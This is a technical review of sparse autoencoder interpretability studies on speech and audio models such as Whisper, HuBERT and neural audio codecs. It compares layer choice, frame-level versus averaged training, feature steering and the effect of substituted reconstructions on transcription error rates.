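In Whisper, 13% of the features at layer 1 are duplicates, compared with under 4% at layer 12. On music, the layer 1 figure rises to 22%. Some duplicates may waste space, but two features that fire on the same frames with different strengths can together describe something that needs two numbers, such as how loud and how bright a sound is. Because coverage lets several features match the same partner, duplicates also mean that the 921 matches between layers 1 and 4 may represent far fewer distinct sounds.

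Early layers share few features. Only 4% of the features in HuBERT's layer 4 have a match in layer 7. Retraining on layer 4 itself recovers 29%, so changing layers reduces the overlap beyond the effect of retraining. Late layers share more, with 24% of HuBERT's layer 10 features and 44% of Whisper's matching one in layer 12, but these layers are only two apart, while the other pairs are three apart. Choosing layer 11 instead of layer 12 in Whisper small should therefore change the dictionary less than choosing layer 2 instead of layer 1, although nobody has compared adjacent layers.

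HuBERT and Whisper share very few features. Even at layer 12, only 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 features match one in Whisper, and only 6 match on music. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' different training data and objectives.

Both dictionaries nevertheless contain a lot of phonetic information. Using 1,000 LibriTTS recordings with phoneme alignments, Aparin and colleagues labeled a feature with a phoneme if more than half the frames where it fires belong to that phoneme. On another 1,000 recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. At layer 12, accuracy was 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. The test is generous, because wrong labels among the other active features don't count against a frame. Even so, these accuracies make it likely that both encoders distinguish the phonemes and that their SAEs divide them up differently,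 as in the invented example where one feature for a sound became two.

### Speech, music and other sounds

Aparin and colleagues also sorted features by the kind of audio they fire on, using the frame-level and recording-level thresholds described in the section on padding. Counting by frame gives different results from counting by recording for the same layers.

When features are classified by recording, music features are the largest group in Whisper, making up 20% to 28% of the total and peaking around layer 5. Speech features peak at about 13% in the middle layers, then drop to a few percent by layer 7. When features are classified by frame, the share of speech features instead rises from about 2% at layer 6 to 3.5% at layer 7. HuBERT has more speech features than Whisper by recording but fewer by frame. Aparin and colleagues suggest that HuBERT responds more to the overall character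 of a recording, while Whisper has more features for local content.

The thresholds may also explain some of this. A feature counts as a speech feature by frame if the share of speech frames it fires on is at least 4 percentage points higher than the share of other frames. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (Huo and Dunbar, 2026) sorts English speech frames into 39 phonemes, so an average phoneme covers about 2.6% of them, and even a perfect detector for it would fail the test. Only detectors for the most common phonemes and features for broader properties, such as voicing, can pass. The 3.5% is therefore a poor guide to how many phonetic features layer 7 has.

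The recording count has the opposite weakness, because one active frame is enough to include a recording. If a speech feature starts to fire once or twice in most songs, this rule no longer classes it as a speech feature, although nearly all its active frames may still be speech.

Features specific to environmental sounds are rare in Whisper and nearly absent in HuBERT. Most features that respond more to environmental sounds than to speech also respond more to music than to speech, so many of them could fairly be described as non-speech features.

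Searching for particular events was more successful. Aparin and colleagues used 1,000 labelled clips to look for single features that separated one label from all the others. They required an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of a label's clips that the feature detects and the share of its detections that are correct.

| Label | HuBERT layers | Whisper layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whispering | 1 to 5 | none reported |
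| Laughter | 1 to 6 | 1, 6 and 9 |
| Sighs and sneezes | between 1 and 7 | between 1 and 7 |
| Breathing, animal sounds | not reliably found | not reliably found |

The best whispering feature, 6106 in HuBERT's layer 4, reached 0.6. These scores are probably optimistic, because the search tried thousands of features at many thresholds and kept the best. Events appear in the first half of the encoder, where HuBERT's dictionaries are least stable, so a retrained layer 4 dictionary could easily lack feature 6106. It might contain another feature for whispering, but Aparin and colleagues don't report whether the second seed had one.

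### Phonemes and words without an SAE

Probing studies are an independent check on the choice of layer because they use the activations directly. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, here the phoneme or word being spoken, from a single activation. If it predicts well, the label is easy to read from that layer's activations.

Huo and Dunbar ran probes on the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, an older speech encoder that also learns without transcripts. On LibriSpeech frames, the phoneme probe for HuBERT was 70% accurate at layer 1, 77% at layer 4 and 86% to 87% from layer 8 on. The word probe, which chose among 8,217 words, reached its highest accuracy, just over 90%, in layers 9 and 10. In wav2vec 2.0, word accuracy peaked in layers 7 and 8, and phoneme accuracy fell from 84% at layer 10 to 74% in the last two layers.

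A probe might recognise "cat" just because the layer represents the sounds in it. To test this, Huo and Dunbar estimated the average activation for each phoneme and subtracted it from every frame of that phoneme. In HuBERT's middle layers, this cut phoneme accuracy to under 30%, but a probe could still identify words. They then removed triphones (a phoneme with both its neighbours). Word accuracy fell substantially in most layers but much less in layers 9 and 10, so these layers apparently represent which word is being spoken, beyond the nearby sounds.

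Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation but don't say whether frames from one recording could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, a probe might recognise a word from a near-identical neighbouring frame, which would raise accuracy at every layer. This leakage would less easily explain the peak at layers 9 and 10, unless neighbouring frames are most alike there.

The peak agrees with the seed test, where layer 10 had the highest coverage of the five HuBERT layers. The two results come from different methods, and together they favour layer 9 or 10 over the last layer. They don't show that the recurring features are the ones that represent words.

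*What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) covers both HuBERT and Whisper, which Huo and Dunbar didn't test. It measures how activations correlate with phoneme or word labels, and places HuBERT's phonetic content in the final layers. In Whisper, phonetic content peaks at an intermediate layer and then declines slightly, while word content keeps rising to the end. That fits Whisper's training, since its decoder has to produce words and parts of words.

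Properties of the voice itself are easier to read from earlier layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025), probes on averaged activations were tested on ten singing techniques, such as vibrato and trill. For HuBERT, probe accuracy was highest at layer 3 (73%) and fell to 60% at layer 12. Dictionaries trained on those two layers predicted pitch best from layer 3, while the formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels, were prominent only at layer 12. Similarly, in *INSPIRE* (2026), a benchmark for finding recordings from instructions, speaker retrieval worked best from the lower to middle layers of HuBERT large.

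### What the decoder receives

Whisper's text decoder reads only the final encoder layer, so explaining its decisions requires different evidence. To study hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues tried to predict from encoder activations whether Whisper would treat a clip without speech as speech. For each layer, they trained one classifier on raw activations averaged over the clip and another on SAE features. They scored each classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a random clip Whisper treats as speech above a random clip Whisper doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

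For Whisper large-v3, the AUC rose with depth for both raw activations and SAE features and was highest in the last layers. Aparin and colleagues plot the results for each layer but give exact figures only for averages over all layers. With the full training set, the averages for large-v3 were 0.77 for raw activations and 0.80 for SAE features. For Whisper small, they were 0.76 and 0.74. The SAE features therefore kept most of the relevant information but had no consistent advantage over raw activations.

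One would expect the AUC to rise with depth, because the label records what the decoder did and each layer brings the activation closer to the decoder's input. Some classifiers may also have learned the noise specific to one collection. A classifier trained on MUSAN noise and tested on another collection, WHAM!, averaged an AUC of 0.46 for Whisper small, slightly worse than guessing.

Changing the activations is a stronger test because it shows whether the decoder uses the information. Aparin and colleagues shifted the 25 most predictive features in one layer of Whisper small and fed the reconstruction to the rest of the model. At layer 12, the share of speechless clips mistaken for speech fell from 73% to 14%. The same change at layer 11 lowered it only to 38%, but the comparison favours layer 12 because they had tuned the size of the change there. At layer 1 the share fell below 1%, but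 the transcripts of real speech became useless, so a low hallucination rate alone doesn't justify choosing a layer.

### Choosing by purpose

The table gives a starting point for each purpose in the two models that Aparin and colleagues analysed in detail.

| Purpose | HuBERT base | Whisper small | Weakest point in the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phonemes | 8 to 10 | a middle layer, checked against 12 | Phoneme labels for SAE features exist only at layer 12 |
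| Words | 9 or 10 | 12 | The word probes read activations, not SAE features |
| Laughter, sighs, whispering | 4 or 5 | 6 | No check that these features recur |
| Pitch and voice quality | about 3 | untested | The probes used averages over whole recordings |
| Decisions passed to the decoder | no decoder | 12 | Tests cover only clips without speech |

For events such as whispering and laughter, HuBERT's layers 4 and 5 are a compromise between event coverage and dictionary stability. Layer 1 also has features for both events, but few of its dictionary features recur. Layer 7 is more stable but no longer has the whispering features. In the middle of Whisper's encoder, only layer 6 has a reported laughter feature.

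Whisper most urgently needs dictionaries trained with a second seed. Repeating the HuBERT test on Whisper layers 1, 4, 7, 10 and 12 would take five more dictionaries. It would also help to test the stability of the features people care about. For a whispering detector, one can search the second dictionary for any feature that separates whispering from other speech and compare the F1 scores. This avoids the strict IoU threshold and works even if the new dictionary has split the old feature in two.

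Answering the phoneme question doesn't require any training, because the released dictionaries cover every layer of both models. The phoneme test that Aparin and colleagues ran on layer 12 could be run on the other eleven. Its score should penalise wrong labels as well as reward right ones, since a frame with 50 active features has many chances to include the correct phoneme.

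## Neural codecs and a Parkinson's detector: single frames or whole-utterance averages

Nearly all the dictionaries described so far were trained on single frames. But many questions about speech concern a whole recording, such as whether the speaker has a British accent or shows signs of Parkinson's disease. Several groups have therefore reduced the frames of each recording to one vector, usually by averaging, and trained the SAE on those vectors.

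### Averaging before or after the SAE

For a recording with T frames, the two procedures are:

- average first: f((x₁ + … + x_T) / T)
- average afterwards: (f(x₁) + … + f(x_T)) / T

Here f is the SAE's encoder, including its activation rule. Without the rule, averaging before or after encoding would give the same result, because the encoder would only multiply by a matrix and add a bias. The rule sets most values to zero, so the result depends on whether the rule is applied to each frame or once per recording.

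Suppose a 12-second recording has 600 frames and a tongue click in three of them. In a frame-level SAE, the click feature has a value of 8 on those frames, while other features reach about 2, so the click is among the top 50. Averaging over the whole recording reduces the click's value to 8 × 3/600 = 0.04, while a vowel feature with a value of 2 on 30 frames averages 0.1. If 50 features average at least 0.1, the click is no longer in the top 50. It would have to last eight frames to exceed 0.1.

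Learning a click feature also barely lowers the loss of an SAE trained on averages. Missing the click adds 8² = 64 to the squared error on each of three frames, or 0.32 per frame over the whole recording, but it adds only 0.04² = 0.0016 to the squared error on the average. In general, missing a sound that lasts n of T frames adds T/n times less to the loss on averages than to the loss on frames, which here is 200 times less.

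Averages over an utterance work better for weak properties that last throughout it. Suppose an accent adds 0.3 along one direction in every frame, and a different set of 60 features for individual sounds has values of 2 in each frame. A frame-level SAE with k = 50 never keeps the accent feature, because it keeps only the 50 largest. If each sound feature fires on 5% of frames, its average is 0.1, so the accent has the largest value in the averaged vector.

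Averaging leaves fewer training examples, since each recording yields one vector instead of hundreds. The 500 million frames in one AudioSAE run would make only about 830,000 averages of 12 seconds each. Getting 500 million such averages would take 1.7 million hours of audio, about thirty times the total length of AudioSAE's training collections.

In practice, single frames provide less than 600 times as much data as whole-utterance averages, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and 12 seconds of speech contain only about 130 phones. The advantage is even smaller for accent, because all 600 frames come from one speaker and the number of speakers limits both methods.

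### Accent in averaged codec vectors

Wang, Feng and colleagues at the University of Southern California published two papers in 2026 under the same main title, *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*. The March paper used whole-utterance averages, and the September paper used single frames. Together they are the closest thing to a comparison of the two methods.

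Both papers study neural audio codecs, a family that includes EnCodec, which Aparin and colleagues dropped from AudioSAE. A codec's encoder turns sound into a sequence of vectors. Its quantiser replaces each vector with entries from learned codebooks, so only the entry numbers need to be stored, and its decoder reconstructs the sound from those entries. Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the vectors the decoder receives.

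The March paper averaged these vectors over the first 30 seconds of each recording, on the grounds that accent information is spread over the whole utterance. The recordings came from Vox-Profile, a benchmark that combines eleven collections of English speech. The paper trained TopK dictionaries with 2, 5, 10 and 20 times as many features as the codec vector has dimensions, and set k to a half, a quarter, a tenth or a twentieth of the number of dimensions, which makes 16 settings per codec.

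Wang and colleagues then used a simple classifier to distinguish American from British speakers, first from the averaged codec vector and then from the SAE's feature values. They scored each version by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and used the difference between the two macro F1 scores as their measure of interpretability. This difference measures how much accent information survives when only k features are active, but it doesn't show whether a person could say what any feature represents.

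DAC, another codec, lost the least in 13 of the 16 settings. SpeechTokenizer did better in the other three, which all had the smallest k. When the classifier had to separate American speakers from those outside North America and the British Isles, SpeechTokenizer lost the least in 14 of 16 settings.

The next test removed part of the information in the feature values. One version recorded only which features were active, as ones and zeros. The other kept the k values, sorted from largest to smallest, but not which features they belonged to. The table shows the results for American versus British speakers, with ten times as many features as numbers in the vector and k at a twentieth.

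| Codec | k | F1 from the averaged vector | Change with SAE features | Change with active or not only | Change with sorted strengths only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 7 | 80.2 | −20.4 | −38.9 | −25.6 |
| DAC | 52 | 79.7 | −3.4 | −9.9 | −4.8 |
| Mimi | 26 | 88.8 | −7.7 | −8.6 | −24.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92.4 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −23.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that EnCodec and DAC represent accent mainly in how strongly features fire, while Mimi and SpeechTokenizer represent it in which features fire. Mimi and SpeechTokenizer were trained partly to imitate speech encoders, HuBERT for SpeechTokenizer and the similar WavLM for Mimi, so one would expect them to contain more phonetic information.

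For EnCodec, the list of active features gave an F1 of 41.3, barely above the 41.1 that a classifier would score by calling everyone American, since 69.9% of the test recordings are American. This isn't surprising with only seven active features for up to 30 seconds of speech. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a small k may put EnCodec at a disadvantage.

The result for DAC is harder to explain. The sorted strengths alone gave an F1 of about 75, although they are just 52 numbers without feature names and can hardly describe how someone pronounces a vowel. They could reflect how much of a recording is silence, since pauses enter the average, or which microphone was used. If the proportions of American and British speakers differed across the eleven collections, a classifier could partly identify the collection instead of the accent. Training on some collections and testing on others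 would show whether this happened.

EnCodec also lost more at higher bitrates. With k at a twentieth, the 1.5 kbps version lost 7 to 10 points, the 6 kbps version 16 to 20 and the 12 kbps version 16 to 23, although all three started within a point of each other. All three have 128-number vectors and therefore the same k, so k can't explain the difference. The lower-bitrate version uses fewer codebooks, which Wang and colleagues suggest makes accent easier to separate out.

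### Steering single codec frames

For the September paper, Wang and colleagues trained on individual frames. They don't argue for the change or test it against averaging, but their new experiment required it. They wanted to alter features and listen to the result, and a codec's decoder needs a vector for every frame. An SAE trained on averages reconstructs only one vector per recording.

They used ten times as many features as the vector has dimensions and set k to a tenth of the number of dimensions. This gives 10,240 features and k = 103 for DAC and SpeechTokenizer, 5,120 and 52 for Mimi, and 1,280 and 13 for EnCodec. They chose these settings because accent results in the March paper had largely levelled off around them. But those results came from averages, and 6 kbps EnCodec still lost 12.3 points at this setting. A good k for an averaged vector may also be wrong for a single frame,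 which contains only one or two of the speech sounds that an average mixes together.

To find features for a trait such as gender, they counted the frames on which each feature was active in an average recording of each group. With counts r₁ and r₂ for the two groups, the feature's score is

s = (r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂ + λτ)

where τ is the median of r₁ + r₂ over the features that fire, and λ = 100. The extra term keeps rare features from getting extreme scores by chance, but at this size it strongly favours common features. If τ is 2, a feature active on four frames in women's recordings and none in men's scores 4/204 = 0.020. A feature active on 60 frames for women and 50 for men scores 10/310 = 0.032 and ranks higher, although it barely distinguishes the groups. The counts are also not divided by recording length, so longer recordings in one group would raise its count for every feature.

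They selected 30 features for each group. To make a woman's voice sound male, they set active male features to α and active female features to −α on every frame, with α between 0 and 20. Inactive features stayed at zero. The codec's decoder then produced speech, and separate classifiers estimated the speaker's gender, age and accent.

Changing gender worked best. As α increased, the predicted probability that a female voice was female fell to near zero in all five codecs. For male voices, that probability rose to nearly 1 in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen3-TTS codec, but rose less in DAC and EnCodec. Older voices became younger in every codec, but young voices did not reliably become older. The largest shift was in SpeechTokenizer, where the predicted age of young adults reached 52. American voices were hard to shift towards a South Asian accent, and in several codecs a larger α sometimes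 reversed part of an accent shift.

As a control, Wang and colleagues changed randomly chosen Mimi features and got smaller shifts, but this probably changed much less of the signal. The average Mimi feature fires on 1% of frames, so 30 random features have only about 0.3 active values per frame in total. The selected features probably fire far more often, because the selection score favours common ones. Random features with matching firing rates would be a fairer control.

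Steering usually raised the word error rate, measured with a separate speech recogniser, and lowered predicted sound quality, so the selected features affect more than the trait. Wang and colleagues also chose the features using the same test recordings that they steered. They argue that this isn't leakage because the method assumes labelled recordings, but the overlap leaves open how well the features would work on new speakers.

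We can't tell from these two papers whether frames or averages are better. They share the data, four of the codecs and the American–British contrast, but the first measures classification from feature values and the second measures changes in generated speech. DAC had the best accent score in most of the March paper's settings, yet its response to accent steering in the September paper was among the most erratic. This may be because the frame-level SAEs represent accent differently, or because the two measures don't agree.

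A simple, direct test would be to run the September dictionaries on the March recordings, reduce each recording's feature values to one vector, and train the March classifier on those vectors. Each vector could have far more than k non-zero entries, so the comparison should also limit both classifiers to the same number of features.

### One vector per patient recording

Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Biomarker*, had a practical reason to train on whole recordings. Their data came from only 260 speakers, 208 with Parkinson's disease and 52 controls, who described a picture in French or English. With so few speakers, there are few examples of anything that distinguishes patients from controls, however many frames each recording contains.

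They first built a detector by training a few layers on top of a frozen Whisper small. One was an attention pooling layer, which averages the frames using learned weights. This partly avoids the problem with the click. If the three click frames receive a weight of 0.1 each, the pooled vector keeps 30% of the click's strength instead of 0.5%. The detector gave the highest weights to quiet stretches, such as pauses and weak or breathy speech.

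The SAE came directly after this layer, so it processed one vector per recording of up to 30 seconds. It had only 64 features, and Plantinga and colleagues saw no benefit from more. In place of TopK, they used a learned mask:

mask(x) = sigmoid(τ(W_m x + b_m))

f(x) = (W_e x + b_e) × mask(x), feature by feature

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first matrix, W_m, determines the mask, which controls whether a feature is on, and the second, W_e, determines how strong the feature is. If W_e gives −4 and the mask is 0.95, the feature value is −3.8. With a mask of 0.05, the value is −0.2, so the feature is nearly off.

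The mask has two advantages over an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty. The sparsity penalty applies to the mask rather than the feature's strength, so it doesn't shrink the values of active features. Feature values can also be negative, so one feature can represent both unusually lively and unusually flat articulation. An ordinary SAE would need two features with opposite directions, and the extra feature matters more in a dictionary of 64 than in one of 6,144. Plantinga and colleagues compared the mask with the usual ReLU rule at four penalty strengths, with four runs each, and report that the mask gave a better overall balance of error and sparsity.

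The printed formula multiplies the raw score by τ, so the mask moves toward 0.5 as τ falls from 1 to 0.2 during the first 200 training steps. For a raw score of −3, the mask rises from 0.05 to 0.35, so a feature that should be off keeps a third of its strength. The schedule was apparently meant to push the mask toward 0 or 1. Dividing by τ would do that, and the code probably does so. Even then, a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, so counting active features requires a cut-off.

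Replacing the pooling layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction lowered the detector's F1 by less than two percentage points, from about 81%. This is a good result for 64 features, but the test set has only 32 speakers, and the pooled vector has to support only one yes-or-no decision, whereas a reconstruction of Whisper's frames would have to preserve what the speaker said.

They then correlated the features with 33 measures of the voice, the text and the speaker.

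| Feature | Closest measure | Correlation with the measure | Correlation with the detector's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61 | Spectral flux, the change between neighbouring slices of sound | 0.85 | −0.94 |
| 26 | Spectral flatness, or how noise-like the sound is | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 13 | Language of the recording | 0.74 | −0.24 |
| 6 | Harmonic-to-noise ratio | −0.68 | 0.79 |

These patterns match known symptoms of Parkinson's disease, which can flatten articulation and make the voice breathy. One feature tracks language, but it has little influence on the prediction. This is reassuring because 73% of patients but only 44% of controls were native French speakers. Feature 61 also correlated with the volume of the putamen, a brain region involved in motor control, but not with the volumes of three neighbouring regions.

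The evidence for feature 61 is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Plantinga and colleagues took one recording from each of the 32 speakers, corrected for 2,112 tests and report a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. With 32 speakers, a correlation of 0.85 gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁹ before correction, and 10⁻²⁰ would require a correlation of about 0.97. The result is still clearly significant after correction, so the correlation is probably real, but some of it may come from the method, because the spectral flux calculation uses the same attention weights that produced the SAE's input.

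Because the whole recording becomes one vector, the features can't show when something happened. The attention weights show which moments the detector relied on, but they are the same for all 64 features. Without new training, one could run the published AudioSAE dictionaries for Whisper small on the same recordings and see which frame-level features are active where the attention weights are high.

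### Singing clips and phone calls

In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, Mariotte and colleagues also used averages, taken over time before the SAE, because they weren't trying to explain how the sound changes over time. Their data was VocalSet, ten hours of exercises by 20 professional singers, and the SAEs had 2,048 features for 768-dimensional activations. Ten hours would give 1.8 million HuBERT frames. The test set has 400 files, so the training set probably had only a few thousand averages, about as many as the SAE had features.

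They trained six SAEs for each selected layer, with k from 512 down to 20. For most values of k, a classifier recognised singing techniques about as accurately from the feature values as from the original averages. For AST, an audio model trained on labelled sound clips, accuracy held until k fell to about 100 and dropped sharply at 20. A singing technique often lasts for a whole clip, so averaging should preserve it.

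Mariotte and colleagues also measured how many features are needed to predict a property such as pitch or loudness. Predictions from the SAE features were about as good as those from the original vectors but relied on fewer dimensions, and the number fell as k fell. They note that this is expected, since an SAE with fewer active features has to concentrate the same information in them. The information can therefore fit into a few features, but this doesn't show that a listener would recognise those features.

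With speaker embeddings, researchers cannot choose between frames and averages, because the speech model has already pooled the frames. In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) studied TitaNet, a speaker recognition model that produces one vector of 192 numbers for each recording. They ran a version adapted to telephone audio on 4- to 8-second segments of customer service calls.

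This gave them about 1.1 million vectors from 29,000 speakers. The segments total 1,200 to 2,400 hours of audio, compared with 2,778 hours in an AudioSAE run, but they provide only 0.2% as many training vectors. Pluth and colleagues tried dictionaries of up to 1,200 features but left the larger ones out of their results because they were under-trained. The largest they report has roughly 600 features, about three times the width of the embedding, and they say they lacked the data for much wider ones.

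They focused on a dictionary with 200 features and k = 20. Feature 15 detected Spanish speakers with a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 95.5%. Most of its false positives were native Spanish speakers speaking English, so the feature partly reflects how a person speaks, not just the language. Feature 74 detected hold music with a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 99.1%.

In larger dictionaries, the Spanish feature split into one for men and one for women. The recall of the best single feature dropped to around 70%, almost exactly the share of women in the Spanish test set (279 of 400). Searching for one best feature made the larger dictionaries look worse at detecting Spanish, although they weren't.

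No dictionary had a feature for English. Pluth and colleagues suggest English is the default because most callers spoke it, which fits the way an SAE's bias can absorb the most common state. When they switched on the Spanish feature for English speakers, the reconstructed vectors moved closer to the average Spanish speaker than to the average English one. They could not interpret most other features by listening to the recordings, and they found no clear features for properties that vary continuously, such as pitch, volume or speaking rate.

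The table lists the five studies. Where a study reports several models or settings, it gives the full range.

| Study | What one training vector covers | Features | Active features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, March | Up to 30 seconds | 256 to 20,480 | 7 to 512 |
| Wang and colleagues, September | One frame | 1,280 to 10,240 | 13 to 103 |
| Plantinga and colleagues | Up to 30 seconds | 64 | Set by a penalty |
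| Mariotte and colleagues | One recording | 2,048 | 20 to 512 |
| Pluth and colleagues | 4 to 8 seconds | 100 to about 600 | 5 to 35 |

### Pooling after a frame-level SAE

Researchers can still use a frame-level SAE to answer questions about whole recordings by pooling its feature values afterwards. Aparin and colleagues pooled by taking each feature's maximum in AudioSAE and its mean over non-zero values in the hallucination paper. The table below compares these rules on invented features in a 600-frame recording.

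| Feature's activity | Plain mean | Maximum | Mean of non-zero values | Share of frames active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 on 3 frames | 0.04 | 8 | 8 | 0.5% |
| 2 on 300 frames | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 on 299 frames, 8 on one | 1.01 | 8 | 2.02 | 50% |
| 0.1 on 597 frames, 8 on 3 | 0.14 | 8 | 0.14 | 100% |

The maximum keeps the click at full strength but does not show how long a feature was active. It is 8 for a click, for a vowel feature with one stray peak and for a feature with constant weak activity. It also tends to rise with recording length, because more frames give more chances for a high value.

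A single stray peak has little effect on the mean of non-zero values, as the third row shows, but this mean doesn't reflect how long a feature was active. Constant weak activity also lowers the mean. The feature in the fourth row responds to the click as strongly as the one in the first row, but its mean is 0.14. The activation rule's threshold can therefore change the pooled value a great deal, because it determines whether values like 0.1 count as active.

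The plain mean equals the share of active frames multiplied by the mean of the non-zero values. Storing that share, the non-zero mean and the maximum would take three values per feature and would be enough to tell all four rows apart.

Max pooling also removes much of the sparsity. If every AudioSAE feature had the average feature's 62% chance of firing at least once in a 12-second clip, the pooled vector would have about 3,800 non-zero values, compared with 50 per frame. The real number is probably lower because firing rates are uneven, but likely still far above 50.

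This may matter for accent. In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues classified five English accents and found that tasks with several classes needed roughly 500 to 3,000 features before accuracy levelled off. They attribute this to accents depending on many cues, such as individual sounds and intonation. Max pooling may also contribute, because it discards how often each feature fires, and accents may differ in how often they activate a feature. The codec dictionaries trained on averages kept most of the accent information in 52 features, but that test had two classes and used different models, so it isn't a fair comparison.

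In the hallucination paper, Aparin and colleagues used the plain mean for the raw activations but a different pooling rule for the SAE features, so the features' small lead on Whisper large-v3 could come from the SAE, the pooling rule or both. Using the plain mean for both would separate the two effects. Accuracy levelled off at 50 to 100 features, so the useful information was concentrated in a small part of the dictionary under the features' pooling rule.

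The choice of average also affects steering strength. To suppress hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues add a multiple of each selected feature's average value to every frame, including those where the feature is inactive. They describe this average as the feature's typical strength over a reference dataset. For the click feature, a multiple of 3 would add 24 to every frame if the average covers only non-zero values, but 0.12 if it covers all frames, so anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which average Aparin and colleagues used.

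## Whisper small and large-v3 run on reconstructed activations: the effect on word error rate

In both of their 2026 papers, Aparin and colleagues replaced Whisper's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the error rates of the transcripts. On English speech, Whisper small made about as many errors as before, while large-v3 made two to three times as many on average. Both models made more errors on Chinese.

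### Substitution step by step

With Whisper small and the dictionary for layer 8, the test goes as follows:

1. Pad a recording to 30 seconds and run it through the encoder up to layer 8.
2. Pass each of that layer's 1,500 activations through the SAE's encoder, which leaves about 50 of the 6,144 features active.
3. Reconstruct each activation from its active features, and undo any scaling from before the SAE.
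4. Put the 1,500 reconstructions in place of the originals and run layers 9 to 12 on them.
5. Let the text decoder produce a transcript from the final vectors.
6. Transcribe the same recordings without the SAE, using the same decoding settings, and compare the two error rates.

Substituting reconstructions into Whisper is a stricter test than training a classifier on them, because Whisper's weights stay fixed while a new classifier can adapt to flaws in its input. If the SAE halves the strength of one direction, the classifier can double its weight for that direction and lose nothing, but Whisper's later layers keep their old weights and receive half the signal. *AudioSAE* (Aparin et al.) trained classifiers on reconstructions for gender, noise, accent and emotion, and found no loss of accuracy. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that in language models, too, a refitted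 readout may still recover information from a reconstruction that a frozen network processes differently.

The effect of a reconstruction error also depends on which layer's activations the SAE reconstructs. Each Whisper layer normalises its input before computing an update, so the size of the update hardly depends on the length of the activation. Suppose the activation is (8, 0) and the next layer's update is (0, 2), so the correct sum is (8, 2). If the reconstruction has the right direction but half the length, the sum is (4, 2), which points in a clearly different direction. The same error at the last layer would do no harm, because no updates follow and Whisper normalises every vector before the decoder reads it.

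Squared error can also hide poor reconstruction when one direction accounts for most of the variance, because an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction even if it loses much of the rest. It therefore helps to report both the reconstruction error outside that direction and the "splice cost", the rise in the model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace the original activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports both for language models.

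Word error rate is a coarser measure than the splice cost, because a transcript changes only when a different token becomes the most likely one. If the probability of the right word falls from 95% to 55%, the loss on that word rises from 0.05 to 0.60 but the transcript stays the same. An SAE can therefore make Whisper much less certain without changing the word error rate. Neither of the two papers on Whisper reports the decoder's loss.

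### A tenth of a point on LibriSpeech

In *AudioSAE*, replacing Whisper small's activations with SAE reconstructions raised its WER on LibriSpeech test-clean from 5.1% to 5.2%. The test set has about 52,600 words, so the increase is roughly 50 errors. Because both percentages are rounded, the actual increase could be anywhere from almost none to about 100 errors.

Test-clean was an easy test for the SAE because it consists of clear recordings of English audiobooks, as does 95% of the speech in the SAE's training mixture. Similar error rates also don't guarantee similar transcripts. If Whisper made its errors on entirely different words with and without the SAE, the two transcripts could differ on about 10% of the words. Scoring the transcript made with the SAE against the one made without it, instead of against the reference, would show how much the SAE changed Whisper's output.

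It isn't clear which layer the result belongs to. Aparin and colleagues write in the caption of their main results table that they inserted the SAE at the last layer, but in the appendix they say all the experiments used activations after the eighth. Both places give the same error rates (5.2% with the SAE alone, and 5.5% and 98.4% at two strengths of steering), so they apparently describe the same runs, and one of the layer numbers is probably wrong. Aparin and colleagues left the steering tools out of their code release, so readers can't check the layer there, but they can repeat the substitution at both layers with the released dictionaries.

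The second inconsistency is in the tests on noise recordings that contain no speech, where Aparin and colleagues shifted selected features to stop Whisper from detecting speech. They counted how often Whisper's probability of "no speech" was below one half. According to the main table's caption, the "No Steer." column is Whisper with the SAE inserted and no features shifted, but its values almost exactly match the appendix figures for Whisper without the SAE.

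| Noise collection | Main table, "No Steer." | Appendix, without SAE | Appendix, with SAE | Main table, with SAE and moderate steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUSAN | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| FSD50K | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| WHAM! | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The column in the main table is probably mislabelled, which affects the paper's headline claim that steering cuts false speech detections by 70%. The average rate over the three collections falls from 0.37 to 0.12, but 0.06 of that drop comes from the SAE alone. Steering then lowers the rate from 0.30 to 0.12, a drop of about 60%.

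The drop on WHAM! also shows that WER alone can miss changes in how Whisper processes some sounds. Substituting the SAE's reconstructions added a tenth of a point to WER on clean speech but removed almost a third of the false detections on WHAM! noise. This change happened to be an improvement, but Aparin and colleagues don't explain it and say it needs further study.

### Five test sets and two models

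In a wider test in the hallucination paper, Aparin and colleagues ran Whisper small and large-v3 with the released dictionaries on three English and two Chinese test sets. The English sets were LibriSpeech test-clean (2,620 recordings), the harder LibriSpeech test-other (2,939), and the English part of FLEURS, a multilingual collection of read sentences (647). The Chinese sets were the Chinese part of FLEURS (945) and AISHELL-1, a corpus of read Mandarin (141,600).

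The table gives WER for English and CER for Chinese, in percent. "With SAE" means substitution without steering.

| Model | Test set | Without SAE | With SAE | Change in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper small | LibriSpeech test-clean | 3.50 | 3.67 | +0.17 | 1.05 |
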